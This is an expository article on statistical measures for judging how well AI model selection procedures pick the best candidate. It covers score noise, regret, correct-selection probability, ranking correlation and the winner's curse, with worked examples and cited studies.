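# Measuring how well AI model selection procedures pick the best system

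## What a selection procedure is and why it needs its own test

People who need an AI system for a job usually test several and take the one that does best. Suppose a software company wants a model to repair bugs in its code. Its engineers run eight models on the same 500 repair tasks and adopt the one that solves the most. The winner solves 396 tasks (79.2%) and the runner-up 394 (78.8%). Margins this small occur in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a public test of 500 bug repairs from open-source projects. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a February 2026 snapshot of the test's 173 entries, two tied at 79.2% and the next scored 78.8%.

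The engineers cannot tell from the counts alone whether the company chose the right model, and they will probably never find out, because the company will not deploy the seven models it rejected. A bad choice goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it, which is the main reason to test the selection procedure separately from the models.

Each of the eight models is a *candidate*. Candidates can also be settings of one training program, successive versions of a model in training, or finished products from different vendors. A candidate's *true performance* is its average result over everything people will use it for, which here means every bug the company will ever give it. A finite test can only estimate this. It yields a *score*, which equals true performance plus some error. The *selection procedure* is the whole rule that turns test results into a choice, including the tasks, the grading,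 the number of candidates and the way of naming a winner. The candidate it selects is the *pick*. The number of candidates is part of the rule because having more of them makes it more likely that error will put the wrong one on top, and also inflates the top score (the winner's curse).

In the example, the 500 tasks are a *validation set*, data used to compare candidates and choose among them. Judging that choice requires a *reference test*, separate evidence that played no part in the choice and stands in for true performance. People often keep calling a benchmark a "test set" after they have started using it to choose models. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives the stricter rule that a test set should be used only once. Where no second test exists, an evaluator can make one by splitting the first. Xu and colleagues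 randomly divide a benchmark's tasks into halves, rank the models on one half, rescore them on the other, and repeat this 200 times. This reveals the effect of luck in which tasks were drawn, but not faults common to the whole benchmark, because both halves contain the same kind of task and use the same grader.

### Where the error in a score comes from

Write θ for true performance and e for error. The gap between the scores of candidates A and B is then

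score(A) − score(B) = [θ(A) − θ(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

The test ranks the two candidates in the wrong order when the second bracket has the opposite sign from the first and is larger in magnitude. An error that affects both candidates equally cancels out.

One source of error is which tasks happen to be in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either count by about 5, so a lead of 2 means little. For the company's test, the standard error of a score is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the lead is only 0.4. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 2,000 tasks would halve it. Giving every candidate the same tasks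 also helps, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions and an unusually hard batch lowers their scores together.

Language models also draw their answers partly at random, so the same model's score on the same tasks varies from run to run. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reran fixed models with new random seeds on 30 competition mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each averaged 32 attempts per problem. Using more tasks reduces this noise, and so does making more attempts at each task. Extra attempts can help a lot, because Wang finds that when an evaluator compares two models question by question, the randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the draw of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points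 to pass the usual significance threshold if the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many attempts lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

Engineers who rerun the same 500 tasks a thousand times will know very precisely how the models do on those tasks, but may still not know how they do on similar ones. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which concerns the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first and not on the second. True performance may differ from both, because the company's bugs may not resemble the benchmark's questions at all.

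Other errors do not shrink as the test gets more items. One is luck in training, which matters when the candidates are training recipes. A developer who trains the same recipe twice, with different random starting weights or a different order of examples, gets two models of different quality. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed that sets both, and the resulting variation was roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a 1,000-item test implies. *Consensus as Privileged Context* found a variation of only 0.3 points over three training runs, so the size differs a great deal between projects. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2018) splits the variance of a validation score into two terms. The first falls in proportion to the number of validation items. The second is the spread of the trained models around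 their own average, which extra validation items do not reduce. Repeated training would average it out, but few developers can afford that for large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore proposes a cheaper substitute, the variation in score across the last few saved versions from a single run.

Training luck counts as error when the candidates are training recipes, because a laboratory that reuses the winning recipe has to train a new model, which may not have the same luck. It doesn't count as error when the candidates are finished models, because a company that buys one keeps the effects of that luck, good or bad.

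Graders also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified grades a repair by running software tests on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model often failed them. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 tasks). In one, the tests load a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. A broken task doesn't affect the choice between candidates if none of them can pass it, but it can if one candidate passes by guessing the hidden name. Very few such tasks are needed to overturn a lead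 of two tasks.

When the grader is itself a language model, the choice of grader becomes a source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Adding items can even make the results more misleading, because the confidence intervals narrow around one judge's ratings. Messing showed this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, by building 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt wording. With 2,000 matches, the intervals contained the target, an average over all the judges and wordings, only 78% of the time. These figures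 describe the accuracy of a score and do not carry over directly to the choice between candidates. Harshness that applies equally to every candidate cancels out in a comparison, but a judge's preference for one candidate's style does not, and Messing's breakdown does not measure the effect of such preferences.

The last source is a test that does not match the intended use. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech, so its scores are precise but measure the wrong thing. Leaked answers have a similar effect. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Scores then partly reflect how much of the test was in each model's training data, which probably differs between candidates. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix either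 problem.

### Accurate scores, accurate rankings and good picks

An evaluator can ask whether the scores are accurate, whether the whole ranking is accurate, or whether the selected system is a good choice. These questions often have different answers.

Raschka shows that scores can be far off and still lead to the right choice. In one example, three models have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%, and a flawed method scores each 10 percentage points too low, at 65%, 60% and 55%. The ranking is unchanged, so the method still picks the best model, but 65% is a poor estimate of that model's accuracy.

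The reverse case needs a few more candidates. Here are five, with their true performance and their scores on two imaginary tests:

| Candidate | True performance | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| B | 74 | 77 | 61 |
| C | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| D | 72 | 72 | 63 |
| E | 71 | 71 | 64 |

Test 1 leads the team to adopt B, which is 6 points worse than A, because it reverses the top two systems. It orders the other nine pairs correctly, and its scores are off by only 1.4 points on average. Test 2 is much less accurate overall but ranks A first. Its scores are off by 10 points on average, and it orders only four of the ten pairs correctly.

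Something similar happens with real models. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, studied methods for choosing a vision-language model, a model that relates images to text, for a new image-recognition task using only a written description. Earlier work had graded such methods by how many of the true top five models they recovered and how well they ordered the top five. Kwon and colleagues ran six methods on 22 tasks with 43 candidate models and compared the methods two at a time. In 25.7% of the comparisons, the method that recovered more of the top five picked the worse model. The method that ordered the top five better picked the worse model in 43.1% of comparisons, which is close to chance. In these cases, following the ranking measure lowered accuracy by an average of 3.32 points for top-five recovery and 2.46 points for ordering.

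The researchers designed two of the six methods themselves to minimise the loss from choosing a system, while the older methods were designed to rank systems well, so the comparison may exaggerate the conflict. However, retuning the older methods for choosing a system did not reverse the result.

The method that scores models most accurately may not be the best one for choosing between them. In cross-validation, an analyst repeatedly trains a model on one part of the data and scores it on the rest. Arlot and Celisse cite a 1992 study by Breiman and Spector in which holding out one data point at a time gave the best estimates of each model's error, but holding out a tenth of the data at a time was better for choosing between models. Part of their explanation is that a good choice depends on correctly identifying which of the top candidates is better. More precise scores for the weaker candidates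 don't help with that.

A selection procedure needs its own measure, based on which model it picks. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), on choosing a language model when human labels are scarce, reports two. One is regret, which is how much worse the chosen models perform than the best one. The other is how often the procedure identifies the best model.

### Who makes these choices, and what a bad pick costs

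Developers make these selections most often, whenever they compare settings, recipes or saved versions of a model. A bad pick loses some performance and can also mislead them about which change helped. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that every claim in the project had rested on one recipe outscoring another, but nobody had checked whether the same recipe would score the same twice. AI agents now face the same problem when they decide which version of their own work to submit. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, an agent's best submission beat its final one by an average of 0.018 on the reward scale, and on some tasks most of the gap was grading noise.

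Readers of public leaderboards choose using evidence that somebody else gathered. Xu and colleagues say these readers include organisations that adopt models, researchers who claim a new state of the art and funding bodies that track progress. When the top entry is first only because of luck, money and credit go to the wrong system.

When a safety team selects the wrong model, most of the harm falls on other people. OpenAI uses evaluation results in its deployment decisions and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. The differences between models are often small. In Messing's safety data, about 94% of the responses were plainly acceptable, so most of the variation came from the remaining 6%, where the judges disagreed. A team that used such a test to choose between two versions of a model might release the less safe one because of which judge it used.

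Until the contract ends, a buyer who picks the wrong system loses money and gets worse work than the rejected system would have done. Many buyers have no test of their own and rely on published scores. Their worst source of error is probably the mismatch between the benchmark's tasks and their own.

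## Choosing a measure of selection quality

Regret and the rate of correct picks are standard measures in ranking and selection, a branch of statistics for choosing the best of several options from noisy measurements. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, date the field to the 1950s, when the options were grain varieties and drug treatments. The field's measures also apply to AI models, but which procedure is better often depends on the measure.

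Suppose a company has four candidates, numbered 1 to 4, whose true accuracies are 80%, 79.5%, 79% and 70%. The company doesn't know these figures and can use one of three selection procedures. Procedure A picks candidate 1 in 60% of cases and candidate 4 in the other 40%. Procedure B picks candidate 1 in 40% of cases, candidate 2 in 35% and candidate 3 in 25%. Procedure C always picks candidate 3, perhaps because its grader is biased.

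Let θ(1) ≥ θ(2) ≥ … ≥ θ(K) be the true performances of K candidates, and let J be the index of the candidate the procedure picks. J is random because a different test might lead to a different pick. P stands for probability and E for the average over many repetitions.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct selection | P[θ(J) = θ(1)] | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Probability of good selection, within 1 point | P[θ(J) ≥ θ(1) − 1] | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
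| Expected regret, in points | E[θ(1) − θ(J)] | 4.0 | 0.425 | 1.0 |
| Expected true rank | E[J] | 2.2 | 1.85 | 3.0 |

B's expected regret, for example, is 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.425 points. The four measures produce four different orders. A ranks first on correct selection, and B and C tie for first on good selection. The order from best to worst is B, C, A on expected regret and B, A, C on expected true rank.

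They differ because each one attaches a different cost to the same pick. Branke, Chick and Schmidt, in *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, define the probability of correct selection through a loss of 0 for the best candidate and 1 for any other, and expected regret through a loss equal to the shortfall in performance. The other two measures fit the same scheme:

| Pick | Correct selection | Good selection | Regret | True rank |
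|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (80%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 (79.5%) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Candidate 3 (79%) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Candidate 4 (70%) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

Selecting candidate 4 instead of candidate 3 produces ten times the regret and a one-third larger penalty in rank, but the same score under correct selection. Procedure A's standing therefore depends almost entirely on how heavily a measure penalizes selecting candidate 4.

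Simulation researchers call expected regret "expected opportunity cost", and machine learning researchers call it "simple regret". Machine learning researchers also call the chance of a wrong pick the "probability of misidentification".

### What the averages run over

Procedure A's 60% describes what would happen if the company repeated the whole test many times on the same four candidates. Anyone who reports such a figure should say what changes between repetitions. If only the tasks change, a biased grader stays biased in every repetition, so Procedure C would look perfectly stable even though it never finds the best candidate.

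Some figures, such as Kwon and colleagues', are also averages over many tasks or pools of candidates. Such an average predicts performance on a new pool only if the new pool resembles the old ones, particularly in how close together the top candidates are. A cautious evaluator may prefer the worst case to the average. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) describes both approaches. A frequentist guarantee must hold for every set of true performances in a stated class, while a Bayesian guarantee holds on average over a prior distribution of true performances.

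After the test, the company may care more about the model it picked than about the procedure's record. For this, Branke and colleagues give Bayesian versions of the measures, which keep the observed scores fixed and average over what the true performances might be. For example, the engineers' top two models repaired 396 and 394 of 500 bugs. If the engineers treat the scores as unrelated and start with no opinion about the gap, the winner has about a 56% chance of being the better model, and the expected regret from choosing it is about 0.8 percentage points.

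### Near-ties

If candidate 2's true accuracy were 79.99% instead of 79.5%, it would hardly matter whether the company got candidate 1 or candidate 2, but B's probability of correct selection would still be 0.40. The measure counts picking a nearly tied candidate as a full failure, so a low value may mean only that the pool contains several nearly equally good candidates.

Near-ties also make it impossible to guarantee a high probability of correct selection for every pool. Hong and colleagues explain this with the theory of hypothesis tests. If candidate X goes from very slightly worse than candidate Y to very slightly better, the test results hardly change, so the probability of picking X hardly changes. It cannot be below 5% on one side of the tie and above 95% on the other, as a 95% guarantee would require. In 1954, the statistician Robert Bechhofer addressed this with the indifference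 zone, in which the procedure guarantees a high probability of correct selection only when the best candidate leads all others by at least some margin δ.

With δ set at 1 point, that guarantee does not apply to the company's pool, because candidate 1 leads by only 0.5 points. A procedure that behaves like A on this pool could therefore still satisfy it. Hong and colleagues cite counterexamples in which procedures that guarantee a correct selection outside the indifference zone fail to guarantee a good selection in general. A guarantee of good selection does imply a guarantee of correct selection outside the zone, because when the best candidate leads by more than δ, it is the only good one. A buyer who wants a guarantee should therefore ask for one about good selection.

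Good selection scores can be too sensitive to the margin. If the company tightens the margin from 1 point to 0.9, C's score falls from 1 to 0 and B's from 1 to 0.75, although neither procedure has changed. The scores also don't reflect how bad a bad pick is. A's score would be 0.60 whether candidate 4's accuracy were 78% or 20%.

### Regret, and the disasters it can hide

Expected regret does not require a margin, and small losses add little to it. In *Selection Procedures with Frequentist Expected Opportunity Cost Bounds*, Chick and Wu (2005) argue that expected regret makes more sense for business decisions than the probability of correct selection. Manski (2026) makes a similar case about medicine in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*. Clinical trials limit the probability of choosing the wrong treatment, but a given probability of error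 should be less acceptable when the treatments differ more.

With two candidates, expected regret is the gap between them multiplied by the probability of picking the worse one. If the gap is tiny, mistakes are common but cost almost nothing. If it is large, they are expensive but rare. The worst case is in between. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation s in the measured difference, expected regret at a gap g is

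g × Φ(−g/s)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Chick and colleagues calculate that this peaks at g = 0.75s, where the chance of a wrong pick is 22.6% and the expected regret is 0.17s. If s is 2 points, the most damaging gap is 1.5 points and the expected regret there is 0.34 points.

One approach chooses the sample size that minimises the cost of testing plus expected regret in the worst case. Without an indifference zone, the optimal test has a 22.6% chance of picking the wrong system in that worst case, whatever each observation costs. When observations cost less, the worst case occurs at a smaller performance gap between the systems. The 22.6% error rate is well above the usual 5% standard, but a more accurate test would add more to the cost of testing than it saved by preventing mistakes.

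For the same reason, a test's error rate at one chosen gap is not enough to determine its maximum expected regret. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) examines a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a new treatment's advantage when that advantage is 0.10. Expected regret at 0.10 is about 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The maximum is 0.0338, and it tends to occur at smaller advantages, which the trial misses more often. A company that replaces its current model only when a challenger is significantly better has the same problem.

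An average can also hide a small chance of a large loss. A procedure D that picks candidate 1 in 90% of cases and candidate 4 in the other 10% has an expected regret of 1.0 point, the same as C's, and does much better than C on correct selection (0.90) and expected true rank (1.3). But C never loses more than 1 point, while D has a 10% chance of losing 10. *Lookahead and Hybrid Sample Allocation Procedures for Multiple Attribute Selection Decisions* (2020) links expected regret to a risk-neutral decision-maker, someone who minds a 10% chance of losing 10 points exactly as much as a certain loss of 1. That attitude is reasonable for a team that makes hundreds of small selections a year, since its losses average out, but probably not for a hospital that chooses one system for five years.

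One remedy is to average the square of regret, which gives 1 for C and 10 for D. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) recommends this measure. In its example, a new treatment is better than the old one by 1 unit, and a planner sees a single measurement of the benefit with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner adopts the treatment only when the measured benefit is positive, there is a 16% chance of rejecting it and losing the full unit, and mean regret is 0.159. The paper's rule instead gives the treatment to a larger share of the population when the evidence for it is stronger. Mean regret rises to 0.209, but mean squared regret falls from 0.159 to 0.113, and the chance of losing more than 0.95 units falls to 1.4%. A company could do something similar by dividing its traffic between two models.

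Evaluators can also report tail measures, such as the probability of losing more than some amount or the average regret in the worst tenth of cases. That average is 1 point for C and 10 for D. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020), which is about choosing decision rules for automated systems from past data, suggests such tail measures alongside ordinary regret.

### Ranks and near-copies

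Expected true rank is easy to explain and does not depend on units, so an evaluator can average it over tests that use different scales. But it does depend on which other candidates are in the pool. Suppose a vendor enters two near-copies of candidate 1, with accuracies of 79.9% and 79.8%, and the three procedures keep picking the original candidates as often as before. Regret doesn't change, but C's expected rank goes from 3 to 5, though it still picks the same model. A's becomes 3.0 and B's 3.05, so A is now ahead of B. With ten near-copies, A's would be 6.2 and B's 7.85. Pools like this are common, because developers often release several variants of one model and a hyperparameter search can produce dozens of nearly identical settings.

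Some studies measure rank in the opposite direction, as the position of the best candidate in the procedure's own list. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) did this for methods that choose a formula to fit a set of data. The researchers placed the true formula among 100 alternatives that fitted the training data better. On two of seven problems, a method based on resampling ranked the true formula 48th and 74th, although the formulas at the top of its list had low error on new data in both cases. The researchers suggest that the method had ranked near-equivalent formulas above the true one. A low rank for the true formula is a failure when the aim is to discover a physical law, but it hardly matters to someone who only needs good predictions.

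### Measures of the whole ranking

Decision accuracy is the share of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of systems that the scores put in the same order as true performance. *DataDecide* (2025) used it to judge whether small trial models can show which training data will be best for a larger model, and averaged it over three attempts with different random seeds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses it for the same purpose.

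It contains the same information as Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. If there are no ties, every pair that is not right is wrong, and *Signal and Noise* derives

tau = 2 × decision accuracy − 1

A decision accuracy of 80% is therefore a tau of 0.6, and random ordering gives about 50% and 0.

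The pick sets an upper limit on decision accuracy but does not fully determine it. A procedure that ranks the candidate of true rank r first gets at least r − 1 pairs wrong. With four candidates and six pairs, decision accuracy can be at most 80% for A, 86% for B and 67% for C.

Decision accuracy counts all pairs equally, including those that don't affect which candidate is picked. If the company's test swaps candidates 1 and 2, the company loses half a point. Swapping candidates 3 and 4 lowers decision accuracy just as much, by one sixth, but the company loses nothing because it still adopts candidate 1. In larger pools, pairs that involve the top candidate are an even smaller share of the total. *DataDecide* compared 25 sets of training data, which makes 300 pairs, and each set appears in only 24 of them. A procedure that put the worst of the 25 first and ordered the rest perfectly would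 pick the worst set every time and still have a decision accuracy of 92%.

Several statisticians have tried to correct this by giving more weight to the top of the ranking. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) reviews versions of tau that do so, including one that looks only at the first k places. The weights make the results harder to interpret, because a weighted coefficient of zero no longer means "no correlation". *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) points out this problem and proposes a rescaling that fixes it. Even after rescaling, the coefficient measures how well a list is ordered rather than how good the selected system is, and Kwon and colleagues' results show how far the two can differ.

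Ranking measures make more sense when the test only produces a shortlist. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a two-stage process in which a method that needs little computation narrows the field and a more computationally demanding one makes the final choice. It reports rank correlation together with regret@k, the true performance of the best candidate overall minus that of the best candidate on a shortlist of k. Regret@k ignores everything else on the shortlist, which is a mistake if every shortlisted system will be tried on real customers. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) constructs an example where two methods have the same rank correlation and regret, but one shortlists much worse systems. It proposes a measure that also accounts for how widely the shortlisted systems vary in performance.

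### Comparison with a random or default choice

A regret of 1 point may be excellent or useless, depending on what the company would have got without a test. If b is the true performance of that alternative, the share of the possible gain that the procedure captures is

(E[θ(J)] − b) / (θ(1) − b) = 1 − expected regret / (θ(1) − b)

A random choice among the four candidates has an average accuracy of 77.125%, so a perfect test would add 2.875 points. B captures 85% of this gain and C captures 65%. A's share is −39% because its picks have an average accuracy of only 76%. The company would do better choosing at random than using A, even though A finds the best candidate more than twice as often as chance would.

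The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the company already uses candidate 3, the possible gain is 1 point. C then captures none of it, B captures 57.5%, and A's share is −300%. If the current model is almost the best, the denominator is close to zero and the share means very little, so evaluators should also report regret in points. When they combine several pools, they should divide the total gain by the total possible gain, because a plain average of the shares would give too much weight to pools with little to gain.

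*Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates. This measure is easier to manipulate. A's regret is 40% of the gap, but adding a candidate with 20% accuracy that no procedure ever picks lowers it to 7%.

For hyperparameter searches, other measures track the selected configuration as the search continues. Overtuning, for example, shows whether searching longer led to a worse choice.

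### Criteria from classical model selection theory

Theorists of statistical model selection distinguish two goals, which Arlot and Celisse call identification and estimation. Identification means finding the true model, the smallest candidate model that contains the process behind the data. A procedure is *consistent* if its probability of finding the true model approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. This probability is close to the probability of correct selection, except that the true model may not be the one that predicts best from a limited sample.

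Estimation means getting good results from whichever model the procedure picks. Let L be a model's excess loss, the amount by which it falls short of the best conceivable predictor. The candidate with the smallest excess loss is the *oracle*. A procedure is *efficient* if the ratio L(pick)/L(oracle) approaches 1 as the data grow. An *oracle inequality* is a statement about a finite amount of data:

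L(pick) ≤ C × L(oracle) + R

It holds either on average or with high probability. If C is 1, then R is simply an upper limit on regret.

Unlike regret, efficiency is relative. Suppose some of the company's tasks are unanswerable, so no system could exceed 90%. Candidate 1 then falls 10 points short of the ceiling, and B's picks average 10.425 points short, which is 4% more. If the ceiling were 81%, candidate 1 would fall 1 point short and B's picks would average 1.425, which is 43% more. B's regret is 0.425 points in both cases. The ratio is more informative when systems are close to perfect and the remaining errors matter most.

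Arlot and Celisse cite a 2005 proof by Yuhong Yang that, in regression, no procedure can both be consistent, meaning that it finds the true model given enough data, and reduce its worst-case error at the best possible rate. A rule strict enough to be consistent will leave out some small effects that would have improved predictions in the meantime. This is why statisticians have kept two popular criteria, BIC for identifying the true model and AIC for estimation.

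For commercial AI systems there is usually no true model to find, so estimation is the more relevant goal. Consistency and efficiency also describe behavior with unlimited data, so they are of little use for predicting which of two procedures will choose better from 500 tasks.

### Matching the measure to the cost of a wrong pick

The general rule is to work out the loss from picking each candidate and average it over the procedure's picks. Suppose the company has 10,000 bugs a year and pays an engineer $200 to fix each one that the model fails to repair. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $20,000 a year, so expected regret is $80,000 for A, $8,500 for B and $20,000 for C. Expected regret is the right measure when losses are proportional to the shortfall, as they are here. It also lets the company add the cost of testing to the cost of mistakes. *Balancing Performance and Costs in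 Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) gives the example of a firm choosing an advertisement, for which maximising profit is the same as minimising lost revenue plus the cost of the trial.

The probability of correct selection fits cases where any wrong answer is equally bad, such as awarding a prize or publishing a claim that one method is best. The probability of good selection is better if small differences don't matter and all larger ones are about equally harmful, provided the company fixes the margin before it sees the scores. Expected true rank is mainly useful when the rank itself has consequences or when the units can't be compared. Decision accuracy suits people who will use the whole ranking or compare many different pairs.

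If one bad pick could do damage that later good picks would not make up for, the company should first set a limit on the chance of a large loss, then compare average regret only among the procedures that meet it. On safety tests, the limit applies to the probability of picking an unacceptable model.

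## How noise and the number of candidates limit the choice

Most selection procedures adopt the candidate with the top score. A simple statistical model predicts how good that pick will be. It assumes that the candidates' true performances follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation t, and that each score is the candidate's true performance plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies a version of this model to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score better.

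### What picking the top score achieves

Let e(k) be the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of k candidates then has an expected true performance of μ + t·e(k).

Scores are more spread out than true performances because error adds to the variance. The standard deviation of the scores is √(t² + s²), so the expected top score is μ + e(k)·√(t² + s²).

Some of the top score's lead over the average is luck. In this model, a candidate with score x has an expected true performance of

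μ + r²(x − μ), where r = t / √(t² + s²)

Here r is the correlation between score and true performance. Putting the expected top score in place of x gives μ + r·t·e(k) for the pick. Subtraction then gives three results:

- Expected gain over the average candidate: r·t·e(k)
- Expected regret: (1 − r)·t·e(k)
- Expected inflation of the winner's score: e(k)·s² / √(t² + s²)

Suppose the candidates' true accuracies average 75% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each candidate attempts 500 pass/fail tasks. Then s is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.94 points, and r is 0.72.

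| Candidates (k) | e(k) | Best candidate's lead over average | Pick's gain over average | Regret | Inflation of top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

For other values of k, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) use the approximation Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2k)) in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*. This is slightly high, giving 1.64 for ten candidates.

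Adding candidates improves the pick on average, because a new candidate replaces the current leader only if it scores higher, and in this model a higher score always means higher expected true performance. Regret, the gap in true performance between the best candidate and the pick, also grows. The pick captures a fixed share r of the possible gain over a random choice, here 72%, so the missing 28% amounts to more points as added candidates raise the possible gain.

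The best candidate is also harder to identify in a larger pool, because more candidates are close to the top. The expected gap between the best and second-best candidates is 2.3 points in a pool of two, 1.1 in a pool of ten and 0.7 in a pool of a hundred, while the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.7 points at every pool size. The best candidate gets the top score about three-quarters of the time in a pool of two, a little under half the time in a pool of ten and roughly a quarter of the time in a pool of a hundred. Judged only by the probability of correct selection, searching a hundred candidates looks worse than searching ten, although its picks are 1.4 points better on average.

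Noise harms the choice more. With 50 tasks instead of 500, s rises to 6.1 points and r falls to 0.31. The pick from ten candidates is then only 1.0 point better than the average candidate, with a regret of 2.1 points, and its score overstates its true performance by 9.0 points.

As with two candidates, regret is highest when the differences in true performance are moderate. For a given s, regret peaks at 0.30·s·e(k), when t is about 0.79s. The 500-task example is close to this worst case.

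The formula measures gain over the average candidate, which may be worse than the system already in use. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. When most changes are harmful, a search can have a positive gain and still make the system worse.

The formulas are much older than language models. Hu and Tang note that the gain formula is the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait will improve when a farmer breeds from the best animals. Psychologists have long used related models to study hiring. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, cite work from 1939 and 1957 and apply the same normal model to applicants and grant proposals. Their measure of agreement between reviewers, inter-rater reliability, is r². They show that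 the share of selected applicants who aren't among the true best depends, to a good approximation, only on this reliability and the proportion selected. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.30, which is within the range they give for grant reviews, averaging three reviewers raises it to 0.56. The 500-task test has a reliability of 0.52, so it separates these candidates about as well as three such reviewers separate grant proposals.

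### The winner's curse

The inflation in the last column of the table is the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worse on average than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. On 14 public benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimate that this effect inflates the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points.

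The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not mean the decision was bad. If all ten candidates had a true accuracy of 75%, the winner would still score about 78% on average. Its score would be more inflated than in the original example, but regret would be zero because every pick would be equally good.

Smith and Winkler considered three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. When the true values of neighbouring options differ by 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The overestimates given here are from the 2007 correction to their paper, which replaced the original figures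 because most were too low.

Inflation and regret are linked by an identity in Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), *Valuing Winners*:

(winner's score − its own true performance) = (winner's score − best candidate's true performance) + regret

For ten candidates in the 500-task example, this is 2.1 = 1.2 + 0.9. Regret depends only on which candidate the procedure picks, so correcting the winner's score afterwards cannot reduce it. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two or more treatments and found that choosing the treatment with the highest average gave the lowest regret. When the treatments were similar, however, splitting the data between choosing and estimating gave a less biased estimate of the chosen treatment's performance.

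Experiments with language models show the same separation. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight ways of running one model, which differed in prompting and in how randomly the model chose its words. With a budget of 64 test questions, they either gave all eight candidates the same 64 or drew eight separate questions for each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the winner's score exceeded the best candidate's true accuracy by 1.1 points with shared questions and 6.9 with separate ones, but regret was almost the same (0.48 and 0.45 points). On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge and reasoning, using separate questions raised the excess from 3.1 to 18.9 points and regret from 0.4 to 2.5.

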